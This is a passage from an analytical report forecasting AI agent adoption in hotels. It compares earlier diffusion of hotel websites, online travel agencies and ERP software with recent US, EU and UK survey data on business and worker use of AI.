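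The study's most useful point for forecasting AI agents is Scaglione and Murphy's warning that the Bass model is "useless during the takeoff phase", because the early data do not yet contain enough information to determine the curve. They propose using what one innovation revealed about a market to forecast the spread of the next, and suggest that their results could help to forecast hotels' use of Facebook. This is a form of reference class forecasting. It assumes that hoteliers who waited for their neighbours to adopt first in 1998 will do so again, which is plausible, but the study did not test it.

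Scaglione, Schegg and colleagues (2005), in *Exogenous factors related to the adoption of an innovation*, compared hotels' registrations with outside trends. General information technology trends were the most relevant, followed by the Swiss stock market index and consumer confidence. The state of the tourism economy came last, and gross domestic product did not matter. Many things rose together in the late 1990s, so a close match between two rising series is weak evidence that one drove the other. Still, the pattern suggests that hotels went online when everybody else did, and that general business figures may predict adoption by hotels better than tourism figures.

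### Whether the websites paid

Fast adoption does not prove that a technology was worth having, particularly when firms copy each other. In *Website adoption and sales performance in Valais' hospitality industry*, Scaglione, Schegg and Murphy (2009) looked for a benefit in hotel revenue. They merged three databases to track monthly revenue per available room (revenue divided by all rooms, including empty ones) at 147 Valais hotels from 1992 to 2003. Some hotels had their own website, some appeared only on a regional portal, and some had no web presence.

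Revenue per room was higher after adoption than before it. It grew faster at hotels with their own site than at hotels on a portal, and fell over time at hotels that stayed offline. The gain was modest, and there was enough evidence of a difference between the periods only for four-star hotels, where average revenue per room rose from 137.95 to 140.40 francs, or 1.78%. If these figures are per night, as is usual for this measure, a 50-room hotel would gain nearly 45,000 francs a year.

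The comparison with offline hotels helps rule out general inflation, as Scaglione and colleagues point out, but it cannot establish cause, because hotels chose whether and when to build a site. An ambitious manager who built one in 1998 may have repainted the rooms the same year, while an owner close to retirement may have done neither. Offline hotels may have lost revenue because they stayed offline, or hotels that were already struggling may not have bothered to build a site. A trial that gave websites to randomly chosen hotels would have separated these explanations, but nobody ran one, and by 2004 too few hotels remained offline to make such a trial easy.

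### Basic use and advanced use

The domain studies record a first step, and an American survey from the same years shows how far businesses went beyond it. *Digital Dispersion* (Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein, 2002) uses a market research firm's data from 86,879 commercial workplaces with at least 100 employees, with the answers adjusted to the second half of 2000. It distinguishes "participation", meaning basic access such as email and browsing, from "enhancement", meaning that the workplace had committed to at least two substantial projects from a list that included internet-based enterprise software and applications for customer service, purchasing or technical support.

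| Share of US workplaces with 100 or more staff, end of 2000 | Basic use | Advanced use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All industries | 88.6% | 12.6% |
| Accommodation and food services | 90.4% | 11.2% |
| Hotels and other accommodation | 97.0% | 14.4% |
| Restaurants and bars | 79.4% | 5.6% |

Accommodation and food services ranked 19th of 23 industry groups in basic use, though the ranking exaggerates the leaders' advantage, since most industries were above 90%. The sector ranked 14th in advanced use, but this figure again combines two different trades. Hotels were slightly ahead of the average American workplace, while restaurants were among the lowest.

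Forman and colleagues knew of no earlier major technology, including electricity, the telephone, the steam engine and the car, that had spread so quickly to such varied industries. They attributed the speed to low cost and immediate benefit. Email worked as soon as a firm connected, and firms soon had to be reachable by email to do business. Advanced use required complementary investments, whose cost varied widely between firms. Most of the industries that led in advanced use had also led in computing two decades earlier. The main exceptions were industries such as wholesale trade, where the internet made it much easier to coordinate the movement of goods.

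The geographic data support the same conclusion. Of the 49 American metropolitan areas with more than a million people, Las Vegas and Orlando had the lowest rates of advanced use, at 9.0% and 10.5%. Forman and colleagues attribute much of the difference between cities to their mix of industries. Hotels alone cannot explain the low rates in these two resort cities, because the average hotel was above the national rate. Restaurants and amusement businesses, at 5.6% and 8.1%, are more likely explanations.

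A workplace with 100 staff is large for this sector, so the survey provides little evidence about family inns. Forman and colleagues cite earlier work showing that very small workplaces rarely made the advanced investments.

An AI agent can belong to either column, basic or advanced. A receptionist who pastes a guest's letter into a chatbot to draft a reply is making basic use of AI, with an ordinary connection and no change to anyone's work. An agent that moves a booking and refunds the difference has to read and write to the reservation system and reach the payment system, much like the customer service applications that counted as advanced. Hotels got email quickly, but few had connected their systems by 2000, so someone who has email in mind will expect agents sooner than someone who has connected systems in mind.

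It is harder to say how long the deeper stage takes, because the American survey covered only one point in time. Scaglione and Murphy cite a study by the economist Edwin Mansfield that tracked depth of use in 30 American railway companies as they changed from steam to diesel locomotives. The companies took nine years on average to go from 20% diesel to 90%. Six of them did it in three or four years, and three took 14 years or more. Expected profit, the size of the company, the age of its steam engines and its cash at the start accounted for about two-thirds of the variation. A hotel that has just bought a new reservation system is like a railway with fairly new steam engines.

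Hotels have not yet completed the deeper stage of adoption. According to Hospitality Net's *European Hospitality*, a study of 1,500 hotels in six European countries, led by the university in Valais where Scaglione and Schegg work, found that basic digital tools were widespread but strategic integration and advanced analytics were still uncommon. Many European hotels use digital tools for prices, sales and performance figures without connecting them, a quarter of a century after most Swiss hotels registered their web addresses.

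### Online travel agencies

Online travel agencies such as Booking.com and Expedia helped set the pace at which hotels moved online. They list rooms from many hotels on one site and take a commission on each booking. Once travellers start their search on an agency's site, an unlisted hotel loses guests without knowing it, which gives it a reason to join. Joining costs almost nothing upfront, since the agency supplies the page, the payment form and the translations, and the hotel pays only when a guest books. But a listed hotel has to update its prices and available rooms online every day, which a hotel with a static website never had to do.

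In the Bass model, the agencies are an external influence on hotels, because a hotelier who has never looked at a competitor's website still notices telephone bookings falling. The agencies were only a few years old in 1999, when Swiss registrations peaked, so they can hardly have caused the first rush to the web. They later influenced how hotels sold rooms.

*Swiss Hotel Distribution Study* (Schegg, 2015) reported that guests made 57.4% of bookings directly with the hotel in 2014, by telephone, email, web form or walking in, and that this share had been falling for years. A later study for HotellerieSuisse (2025), the Swiss hotel association, put direct bookings at 60.4% and online agencies at 35.8%, which leaves less than 4% for all other channels. If the two studies are comparable, direct bookings have not shrunk since 2014, so the online agencies have lately grown at the expense of older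 intermediaries such as tour operators.

Hotels joined even though many disliked the terms. City hotels and those with 50 to 100 rooms gain the most from the agencies' international reach, but according to HotellerieSuisse, 45% complain of undercutting and 68% of poor access to data about their own guests. Since December 2022, a Swiss law known as the Lex Booking has stopped platforms from dictating the prices that hotels charge elsewhere, but the association still sees pressure from the agencies. Balsiger (2022) found that hotels learn to "play the algorithmic game" by adjusting to the platforms' ranking systems, which accommodates the platforms' power more than it counters it. Small independent hotels in the countryside and the Alps depend less on the agencies because their regular guests book directly.

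An owner may therefore be slow to adopt a technology for the hotel's own benefit but quick to accept one guests have already chosen. Forecasts based only on a hotel's costs and savings miss this difference.

### Booking through AI assistants

AI assistants could become the next channel of this kind. Hospitality Net's *HN Brief* (2026) reported that in June 2026 IHG, the group behind Holiday Inn and InterContinental, launched a booking app inside ChatGPT that covers its more than 7,000 hotels. If travellers start asking an assistant for a quiet room near the station, they will not see hotels that the assistant cannot book, just as people who search through the agencies do not see hotels that the agencies do not list.

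The launch also shows how easily a count of adopters can mislead. One decision at head office put thousands of hotels on a new channel in a single day. A survey asking hotels whether they accept bookings through AI could record a large jump, even though front desk staff might notice no difference between these bookings and those from the company's website. Because the assistant works for the guest, a hotel can receive bookings from it without using an agent of its own.

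Independent hotels may need to do even less to adapt to AI assistants. An assistant needs current prices and availability for each hotel, and online agencies already have both for the hotels they list. The easiest way for a traveller's assistant to reach a family hotel in the Alps is therefore through an agency the hotel joined years ago. Guests would then book differently, the agency would do the technical work and collect its commission, and the hotel would carry on as before.

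The push could still reach inside the hotel through enquiries. A traveller who wants to arrive at midnight with a large dog might write to one or two hotels today, but an assistant can write to ten with no extra effort. Hotels would receive several times as many messages for the same number of bookings, and a night receptionist could not answer them all. The hotels that replied within seconds would win the guests, giving the others a reason to install agents whatever they thought of the technology. This is conjecture, and it depends on travellers handing over the whole search, which most may not want to do for a holiday they enjoy planning. The share of bookings that comes through assistants would be an early sign, since the agencies' power over hotels depends on the guests they bring.

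## Enterprise software and hotel management systems

An AI agent that moves a guest's booking has to change the hotel's records, and most businesses keep their records in several programs that do not share data. Firms have worked on this problem for three decades, mainly by using enterprise resource planning (ERP) software. The research firm Gartner coined the name in 1990, and the German company SAP released R/3, the best-known early product, in 1992. A forecaster who expects connecting agents to records to be the slow part of adoption can use the spread of ERP, and of its hotel equivalent, the property management system, as a reference class.

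### Why installation takes years

Suppliers sell ERP software in modules, which typically cover planning, purchases, marketing, sales, customer relationships, finance and human resources, according to Eurostat's *E-business integration* (2024). When a wine merchant without ERP sells forty cases to a restaurant, a salesperson records the order, a warehouse worker enters it again to reduce the stock, and a bookkeeper types it a third time to send the invoice. With ERP, the modules share one database, so a single entry records the order, reduces the stock and sends the invoice.

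Before that can happen, the firm has to clean its records. A restaurant group with 30 branches may have bought the same tomatoes under a dozen names, and the new system will list a dozen products until somebody merges them. Programs that the firm wants to keep, such as its tills or payroll, need connections to the new database, and technicians have to retest each connection whenever either side changes. Staff have to learn the new screens while doing their usual work. Few European tourism firms train their staff in information technology. The average share that did so fell from 13.0% in 2019 to 9.9% in 2022, according to the EU Tourism Platform, although the pandemic probably explains part of the drop.

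Mismatched procedures can cause more trouble than any of this. The management scholar Thomas Davenport warned in 1998 that an enterprise system imposes its own logic on a company. The supplier builds in one way of approving a purchase or valuing stock, and a buyer that works differently must change its procedures or pay programmers to change the software. The supermarket chain Lidl chose to change the software, because it valued stock at the purchase price and SAP's standard retail system used the selling price. Lidl abandoned the project in 2018 after seven years, at a cost the German press put at about €500 million.

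Hershey, the American chocolate maker, got its system running but still had trouble filling orders. It spent $112 million on three connected systems and squeezed a four-year plan into 30 months, partly to finish before the year 2000, when many older programs were expected to fail. The last parts went live in July 1999, just as shops were ordering sweets for Halloween. Hershey could not deliver about $100 million worth of orders, even though much of the chocolate was in its buildings, and its profit for the quarter fell by 19%. In busy seasons, workers had always put extra stock wherever there was room and remembered where it was, but by most accounts nobody had entered those places in the new system as storage.

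### What firms gained

*Which Came First, IT or Productivity?* (Aral, Brynjolfsson and Wu, 2006) tests whether ERP makes firms perform better or whether firms that perform well buy ERP. It uses records of 623 large American companies that were customers of one supplier between 1998 and 2005, with separate dates for buying the software and starting to use it. Firms' performance was not higher when they bought the system, as it should have been if success led them to buy. It was higher only once the system was in use, which suggests that the software caused the gain. The evidence comes from large firms that started using the system, so it does not show how often firms buy ERP and never use it.

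Hitt, Wu and Zhou (2002), in *Investment in Enterprise Resource Planning*, compared SAP's American customers with other firms. The customers did better on most financial measures, but their performance and productivity dipped shortly after installation. A small hotel would find such a dip harder to survive than a large manufacturer.

*ERP Integration as a Strategic Capability* (2026) applies the argument to whole countries. It finds that large EU firms use ERP more in countries with stronger records on skills, research and innovation, and concludes that buying the software is not enough without complementary investment in people and organisation. That conclusion is plausible and fits the dip, but the data support it only weakly because they measure the share of large firms that use ERP, not what those firms gain from it. The study also fills gaps in the series by interpolation and extrapolation.

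### How far ERP has spread

In 2023, 43.3% of EU firms with at least ten people used enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, up 5.4 percentage points from 2021, according to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. Eurostat's *Larger enterprises used more e-business apps in 2025* gives 2025 rates of 41% for small firms, with 10 to 49 people, and 89% for large firms, with 250 or more. Small firms make up about 83% of the total and large ones 3%, so the overall rate for 2025 should be about 46%, assuming that use among medium-sized firms changed roughly in step with the rest. At that pace, half of EU firms with at least ten people will use ERP shortly before 2030, nearly forty years after Gartner named it.

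The table adds Bulgaria, a late adopter, whose 2025 figure comes from the National Statistical Institute's *ICT usage and e-commerce in enterprises*. The last two columns are calculated from the adoption rates, assuming that adoption follows a logistic curve and that every firm eventually adopts.

| Group | 2023 | 2025 | Growth rate k per year | Years from 10% to 50% at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
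| Small firms, EU | 37.9% | 41% | 0.065 | 34 |
| Large firms, EU | 86.3% | 89% | 0.125 | 18 |
| All firms surveyed, Bulgaria | 21.7% | 26.6% | 0.134 | 16 |

Every time in the table is longer than the 15 years electricity took to make the same climb in factories, and far longer than the two to four years hotels typically took to get a web address. The figures are rough, because Eurostat rounds the 2025 percentages and they cover only two years. Rounding alone means the small-firm figure could be between 29 and 40 years. The estimate also depends on the assumed ceiling. If only 60% of small firms will ever want ERP, k is about 0.115 and the climb to half of all small firms takes 28 years.

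Firm size matters much more for the adoption of ERP than for that of simpler technology. In 2023, 94.7% of large EU firms and 75.6% of small ones had a website, a gap of 19 percentage points. For ERP the gap was 48 points. A small firm can pay someone to build a website, but ERP takes much of its own staff's time, and a firm of 15 people may have nobody to spare. It may also have less to gain from ERP, since the owner can check the stock by looking in the storeroom.

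Less data is available for hospitality. Eurostat's commentary for 2023 lists the sectors where more than 40% of firms used ERP, and accommodation and food service is not among them. The lowest rate was 33%, in construction, so the rate for accommodation and food service was between 33% and 40%. That rate combines hotels with restaurants, which already differed widely in their use of connected systems in 2000. It may also include hotels that reported their property management system as ERP, since both kinds of software share information between departments.

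Digital adoption varies even more between countries than between sectors. Eurostat counts a firm as having a basic level of digital intensity if it uses at least four of 12 digital technologies. In 2022, 53.2% of accommodation and food service firms in the EU reached that level, compared with 92.5% of travel agencies and related reservation businesses, according to the EU Tourism Platform's *Digital intensity in EU tourism and hospitality sectors* (2024). The share of hospitality firms below the basic level ranged from 15.7% in Denmark to 79.7% in Greece. A single forecast for European hotels therefore averages over countries that may be decades apart in adoption.

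### The property management system

The property management system is the program a receptionist uses when a guest arrives. It holds reservations, assigns rooms, tracks which rooms the housekeepers have cleaned and keeps each guest's bill, including charges from the restaurant and bar. Online travel agencies get prices and room availability from it, often through a separate program called a channel manager. Door locks and card terminals may also connect to it.

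An AI agent needs broad access to the hotel management system to sell a guest a late checkout. It has to check when the next guest is due in the room, apply the hotel's price, add the charge to the bill, tell the housekeepers and extend the key card. If it can only read the reservations, it has to leave everything after the first step to the receptionist, and the hotel saves very little work.

European official statistics do not count the hotels that run a property management system. Eurostat's business survey covers ERP and software for customer relations and data analysis, and excludes firms with fewer than ten people, which rules out many family hotels. The OECD's *Measuring the digital maturity of tourism businesses in Slovenia* (2025) found few indicators designed for accommodation businesses and proposed adding questions to existing surveys. Property management systems are probably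 much more common than ERP, because a hotel that sells rooms on several websites will soon double-book without one. The smallest guesthouses can manage with a spreadsheet or a paper diary.

The number of hotels that have moved to a cloud version is just as uncertain, and it matters more for agents. Older systems run on a computer in the back office, and a technician may have to set up each new connection hotel by hotel. With a cloud system, the supplier can build one connection and offer it to all its customers. The nearest official figures cover all industries. Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026) reports that 53% of EU businesses bought cloud services in 2025, and The Brussels Times' *EU cloud computing use surges, adoption triples in a decade* reports that 30.1% of those used them for ERP. About 16% of all businesses therefore ran ERP in the cloud, roughly a third of those that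 had ERP. Hotels may be ahead of that because they have to send prices to the agencies every day, but no official figure confirms it.

### Franchises and split ownership

In a common hotel arrangement, an investor owns the building, a management company employs the staff, and a brand such as Holiday Inn supplies the name, loyalty scheme and reservation system in return for a percentage of room revenue. The brand usually specifies which property management system the hotel may use. Before the hotel can use an agent that changes bookings, the owner has to pay for it, the management company has to train staff to work with it, and the brand has to let it connect to the hotel's systems, so any of the three can delay it.

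Hotel owners and brands also have different incentives. Suppose a franchised hotel earns €4 million a year from rooms and pays the brand 5% of that. An agent that saves €60,000 in front-desk wages earns the brand nothing, while one that raises room revenue by 2% earns it €4,000 a year at almost no cost, which adds up to millions of euros across several thousand such hotels. Brands therefore have more reason to develop agents that bring in bookings than agents that save labour. Labour-saving agents depend on owners, who may plan to sell the building in three years.

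Ian Wilson, a former senior vice president at the Marina Bay Sands resort in Singapore, blames this structure for the industry's slow progress. In *When the Industry That Loves Talking About Change Refuses to Actually Change* (Hatter, 2026), an interview with Richard Hatter, he says hotels' use of AI is largely superficial, with separate tools hiding deeper obstacles in how brands charge fees and in owners' limited access to data. At Marina Bay Sands, he noticed that the casino based its decisions on data analysis while the hotel next door ran largely on instinct, and he built a team of ten data specialists for the hotel. This is one man's view, and he now works on AI and data, which gives him a reason to find the industry backward. But the problem he describes is easy to recognise, because the brand holds a guest's history across the chain, and an owner who buys an agent independently may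 have to run it on one building's records.

Franchising can also speed up adoption. Once a brand has approved an agent and connected it to the system its hotels share, it can require them to use the agent if they want to keep the brand name. IHG's booking app inside ChatGPT spread this way, though it needed only the reservations that the brand controls. Adoption among chains may therefore start late and then climb steeply, while independent hotels, whose owners can decide quickly, adopt one at a time.

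### How well the comparison fits agents

Agents that change records face much the same obstacles as ERP did. A hotel's records have gaps like Hershey's unregistered storage. The receptionist knows that room 14 gets noise from the kitchen and that a regular guest's company pays for the room but not the minibar, but neither fact may be in the system. An agent that works only from the records could put a light sleeper in room 14.

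In 2025, Bulgaria's National Statistical Institute found that among firms that had considered using AI but did not use it, 51.8% said it was incompatible with their existing equipment, software or systems. More of them, 72.7%, lacked the expertise, and 55.7% thought the cost was too high. But only 5.6% of non-users had considered AI at all, so firms that named incompatibility make up less than 3% of all the firms surveyed.

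Unlike ERP, agents can do some of the installation work themselves, which is one case of a broader argument that they remove obstacles to their own spread. An agent can merge duplicate guest records, write the code that links two programs and test the link overnight. Some agents don't need a link because they operate a program through its screens as a clerk would, reading the display, moving the pointer and typing. This works even on a system that predates the web, so hotels with a computer in the back office might not need to replace it. The brand or the software supplier can still forbid automated access in its contract. An agent that logs in with a receptionist's password can also do everything the receptionist can, and its mistakes are recorded under the receptionist's name.

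Agents speed up decisions less than they speed up technical work. Lidl had enough programmers, but it never decided to value its stock in the way its new software required. If two hotels in a group charge differently for guests who fail to arrive, an agent can find every exception the staff have made in five years, but a manager still has to choose the rule and tell the hotel that has to change. How closely the spread of agents follows ERP's timetable depends largely on how much of ERP's delay came from technical work and how much from choices like this one. Lidl and Hershey had plenty of both, and nobody seems to have measured the split across firms.

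A hotel can also start smaller than an ERP buyer could. Hershey moved its order processing to the new system all at once, and when that failed it could not ship. A hotel can let an agent handle late checkouts for a month, with a receptionist approving each one, and stop if it goes badly. This makes a first attempt less risky and should bring first use forward by years compared with ERP. Starting small does less to increase depth of use, because each further task, from refunds to group bookings, needs its own data, permissions and rules.

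The ERP comparison is therefore a good guide to the spread of agents with authority over bookings and money, though it probably predicts adoption that is too slow even for them, and a poor guide to agents that only answer questions. It may mislead most about the smallest businesses. About 59% of small EU firms have no ERP, and many will never buy it. An agent that copies each day's bookings from a diary into the accounting program would give a ten-room inn part of what ERP offers without a new database, so the inn could adopt the agent without ever having adopted ERP.

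## Business use of AI since 2022

The four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 are a reference class. A forecaster who uses them does not have to argue that a hotel's AI agent resembles a lathe or an accounting system, and the data include hotels and restaurants. But the data cover only the early part of the adoption curve, where Scaglione and Murphy warned that the Bass model is useless, and mostly concern chat tools rather than agents.

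### The American business survey

In September 2023 the US Census Bureau began asking businesses about AI in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. It surveys about 200,000 businesses every two weeks and each business every twelve weeks. In the first month, 3.7% of employer businesses had used AI in the previous two weeks. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) gives later figures of 10% in October 2025, 17% a month later and 24% by October 2026.

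The bureau changed its question in November 2025, so plotting these numbers as one line shows a 70% jump in AI use in a month, which overstates how fast firms changed. Until then the bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about "any of its business functions". A restaurant that used a chatbot to write an advertisement for its Sunday lunch should have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one.

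No single multiplier converts the old figures into new ones. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note published by the Federal Reserve, finds that reported use rose by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing after the survey question was broadened. The narrower question probably caught most use by lawyers and consultants, because they sell the documents that AI helps them write, but it missed factories that used AI only in the office. Hotels and restaurants are probably more like factories in this respect.

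The bureau changed the wording again in October 2026. An executive order had renamed the technology, so the survey now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI" and explains in brackets that it used to be called AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, wondered whether the new name would affect the answers, but it seems to have made little difference. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a table of every reading by the consultancy Kent Applied, lists 24.6% for the last survey with the old name, then 24.2% and 25.0% for the next two. The figure had fallen by more than a percentage point between two surveys in early 2026 with no change of wording.

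### The growth rate

Each wording can still give a growth rate for the period it covers. The table adds the EU, from Eurostat's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026), and the UK, from official figures in *AI and digital maturity in UK travel and hospitality operations*, a report by the telephone company NFON. The last two columns are calculated from a logistic curve in which every firm eventually adopts.

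| Group | Earlier reading | Later reading | Growth rate k per year | Years from 10% to 50% at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US businesses, narrow question | 3.7%, September 2023 | 10%, October 2025 | 0.51 | 4.3 |
| US businesses, broad question | 17.3%, November 2025 | 24.6%, October 2026 | 0.50 | 4.4 |
| EU firms with 10 or more staff | 8.1%, 2023 | 20%, 2025 | 0.52 | 4.2 |
| UK businesses | about 10%, September 2023 | 29%, June 2026 | about 0.5 | about 4.5 |

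Statistical offices on two continents found nearly the same growth rate in business use of AI, although they asked different questions of different firms. Their agreement is better evidence than any single survey. At a rate of 0.5 a year, the ratio of users to non-users grows by about two-thirds annually. Adoption then rises from 10% to 50% much faster than it did for factory electrification, which took 15 years, and somewhat more slowly than it did for hotel websites.

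Ignoring the change of question would distort this result. A line from 3.7% in September 2023 to 25.0% in November 2026 gives a k of 0.69, which shortens the climb to 3.2 years. The result also depends on the months chosen. Use barely changed between November 2025 and early February 2026, so starting in February gives a k of 0.66 under the broad question alone.

The assumption that every firm will adopt AI is also doubtful. *The New AI Divide* (2026), an analysis of the Census data by the office-space company WeWork, reports that 61.6% of businesses with no plans to use AI think it does not apply to them. Some of them will change their minds, as many restaurants did about card payments, but four years of data are not enough to tell how many.

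The Census Bureau also asks firms whether they expect to use AI within six months, and their answers can be used to check the curve. Goldschlag, writing for the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, found that these answers had predicted later use well and had anticipated the faster growth of early 2025. WeWork's assessment was less favorable. In January 2026, 22.4% of businesses expected to be using AI by July, and 21.7% were. By then, businesses expected growth of only 2.8 percentage points over the next six months, and WeWork concluded that adoption was cooling. But the share using AI rose by 2.9 points in the following 14 weeks.

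### Firms, workers and depth of use

At the end of 2025, estimates of AI adoption from American surveys were 18%, 41% and 78%, and Allen explains how all three can be right. The Census Bureau's 18% is the share of firms that use AI. The 41%, from a household survey, is the share of workers who use generative AI for their jobs. The 78%, from a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of executives, is weighted by employment, so it includes workers who never use AI.

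Firm size accounts for much of the gap. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of American firms but employ only 27% of workers. Firms with 250 or more make up 0.9% of firms and employ 56% of workers. In Willison's averages of the six surveys to early October 2026, 40.7% of the largest firms used AI, compared with 22.1% of firms with 10 to 19 employees. Allen also suspects that some Census respondents don't count minor use, and that executives feel pressure to report AI as an efficiency measure.

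Small firms began to catch up only recently. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) found significant growth in AI use between December 2025 and May 2026 only among firms with 20 or more employees. By October, average use among firms with one to four employees had reached 23.3%, slightly above that of firms with five to 19. In Europe, Colajanni's *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (2026) found that small and medium-sized firms were behind larger ones in every country she examined.

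Other estimates of business adoption are much higher. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69% of firms used AI, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026. That series comes from Ramp, a corporate card company whose customers are unlikely to be typical of all businesses. A forecaster can therefore put current US adoption at a quarter of firms or at more than half, and that choice shifts the forecast by years even before they choose a reference class.

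The best evidence on how much adopters do with AI comes from extra questions that the Census Bureau added between November 2025 and February 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed the answers of about 117,000 businesses, roughly 10% of those approached. It found that 18% of firms used AI in some business function, or 32% when weighted by employment. Of those that did, 57% used it in three or fewer of 15 functions. The most common were sales and marketing (52% of users), strategy and business development (45%) and information technology (41%). The least common were distribution, production and sourcing, which in a restaurant cover the kitchen, the dining room and the suppliers.

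*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* also reports workers' use of AI separately from firms' use. Workers used AI in their tasks at 23% of firms, while 18% of firms had put it into a business function, so at some firms the workers started first. Writing was the main use. Two-thirds of adopters used AI only to help people with tasks, not to replace any of their work, and 2% had cut jobs because of it. According to WeWork's reading of the same data, 64.3% of adopters had changed nothing about their operations and made no investment, while about 15% had designed new workflows and a similar share had trained staff. Most adopters have so far not made the complementary investment that electric power and ERP software required.

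The average British adopter used 1.4 AI technologies in 2023 and 1.6 in 2026. *New data claims small businesses haven't expanded their use of AI* (Hale, 2026) treats this as near-stagnation, but the average understates growth among existing users, because the number of adopters tripled and newcomers usually start with one tool. If the newcomers average 1.2 technologies each, for example, the original adopters have gone from an average of 1.4 to 2.4.

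Time spent is a better measure of how deeply AI is used, and it is still low. In the Yotzov survey, executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over three years. Allen reports that 41% of American workers used generative AI for work in November 2025, but only 12% had used it daily in the previous week.

### Hotels and restaurants

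As measured by the Census Bureau's narrow question, 1.3% of accommodation and food service businesses used AI in early 2024, one of the lowest shares of any sector. Garcia Luna (2026), in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis article *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly*, reports that the share was still under 10% two years later, even under the broad question. Nearly 40% of businesses in the information and professional services sectors were using AI at the time. The two hospitality figures can't be used to calculate a growth rate because they come from different questions. Goldschlag adds that estimates for single sectors have standard errors of one to three percentage points, which are large relative to a share below 10%.

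NFON reports that hospitality is also among the sectors that use AI least in the UK, and attributes this to the small size of its firms. Size cannot be the main reason in the United States, where Garcia Luna gives a rate of 17% for all firms with fewer than 20 employees, well above the figure for hospitality. A more likely explanation is that much of the work happens away from a screen.

Individual workers in the sector use AI much more than these figures suggest. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) reports the quarterly share of hospitality workers who use generative AI for their jobs.

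| Quarter | Share of US hospitality workers using generative AI for work |
| --- | --- |
| Q3 2024 | 14.6% |
| Q4 2024 | 13.6% |
| Q1 2025 | 19.4% |
| Q2 2025 | 22.8% |
| Q3 2025 | 16.6% |
| Q4 2025 | 20.9% |
| Q1 2026 | 29.5% |
| Q2 2026 | 30.5% |

Much of the dip in the summer of 2025 probably comes from the small sample, since a quarter of the sector's AI users are unlikely to have stopped using AI and then started again. The rise over the whole period is too large to be noise, and it gives a k of 0.54, close to the rate for firms. Among all American workers, the share rose more slowly over the same period, from 33% to 45%. Hospitality workers are therefore catching up, and their share in mid-2026 was roughly that of the whole workforce two years earlier.

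A worker can use AI without the employer having adopted it. A waiter who uses a phone chatbot to translate an allergy question counts in the table, even if the restaurant's owner truthfully tells the Census Bureau that the business uses no AI. Large chains also employ many of the sector's workers but make up very few of its firms.

The picture among hotel chains looks completely different. The hotel consultancy h2c surveyed about 100 hotel groups with some 1.3 million rooms, and 91% of them already used AI, as Caribbean News Digital reports. Another 8% planned to start within one to two years. They used it to communicate with guests, set prices, manage their reputation and automate internal work. But only 28% had a company-wide strategy led by senior management. Most of the rest ran pilots, projects in single departments or separate tools. (The outlet's count of just over 800 properties can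 hardly be right, because it would give each hotel about 1,600 rooms.)

Both surveys can be accurate, because chains are a tiny share of hospitality businesses. Suppose a region has 10,000 such businesses, including 100 hotel chains. If 91 of the chains and 8% of the other businesses use AI, the total is 883, or 8.8%. If all the chains stopped using AI, the Census Bureau's figure would fall by less than one percentage point, but many guests could notice, because those 100 chains might own or run a large part of the region's rooms.

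The two surveys also have different thresholds for adoption. A chain with 200 hotels counts as an adopter if one department uses one pricing tool. The owner of a franchised hotel may rely on prices that the brand's software recommends without thinking of this as using AI, and would then answer no. Chains that answer a survey about hotel technology are probably keener on technology than those that don't, which would push the 91% up. The 28% is more useful for forecasting the spread of agents, because a hotel group has to agree on data, permissions and responsibility across departments before an agent can change bookings in all its hotels.

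### Four technologies on one clock

Esposito and Zhang compare AI with electricity, personal computers and the internet by counting the years since the first usable product of each. They count electricity from the Niagara Falls power line in 1896, personal computers from the first mass-market models in 1977, the internet from its commercial opening in 1995, and AI from GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019.

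AI has spread quickly by this measure, but not uniquely so. By the second quarter of 2026, seven years after GPT-2, 45% of employed American adults used generative AI for their jobs. The internet had reached 42% of workers at year six, while computers had reached 25% at year seven and did not pass 45% until year 16. Firms have lagged behind workers in adopting AI, with 24% of businesses using it by October 2026. By comparison, electric motors supplied a tenth of factory power at year eight. Household use follows a similar pattern. The share of adults using generative AI at years five and six matched the share of households with internet access at year five.

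Measuring AI's spread from 2019 is questionable because hardly anyone used GPT-2 at work. Esposito and Zhang also give dates for the arrival of a mass standard (1981 for the IBM PC and November 2022 for ChatGPT) and for earlier technical breakthroughs. The table below, calculated from their dates and figures, shows how many years each technology took to reach a similar level of use from each starting point.

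| Technology and level reached | From the breakthrough | From the first usable product | From the mass standard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generative AI, 45% of workers (2026) | 13.5 years (2012) | 7 years (2019) | 3.5 years (2022) |
| Computers, 46% of workers (1993) | 22 years (1971) | 16 years (1977) | 12 years (1981) |

AI spread about 1.6 times as fast as computers when measured from the breakthrough, a bit over twice as fast from the first product, and more than three times as fast from the mass standard. The comparison with the internet depends just as much on the starting point. AI spread about as fast as the internet if measured from 2019, and nearly twice as fast if measured from 2022. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) in effect used the later date in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* when they wrote that the internet took about five years to reach adoption levels that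 AI reached in two.

The growth rate k avoids this problem because it depends only on how the share changes between two readings. It is about 0.3 a year for generative AI at work since mid-2024, about 0.3 for the internet at work from 1997 to 2001, and about 0.1 for computers from 1984 to 1993. By this measure, AI at work resembles the internet. That doesn't mean its use will become universal, because the share of workers online was 42% in both 2001 and 2003. Many jobs did not need the internet, and jobs such as cleaning rooms or washing dishes may not need a chatbot.

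Some other technologies have spread much more slowly. Goldschlag notes that the first industrial robot entered use in 1961, and that 60 years later only 12% of American manufacturing establishments used robots. For manual hotel jobs, robots may be a more relevant comparison than the internet.

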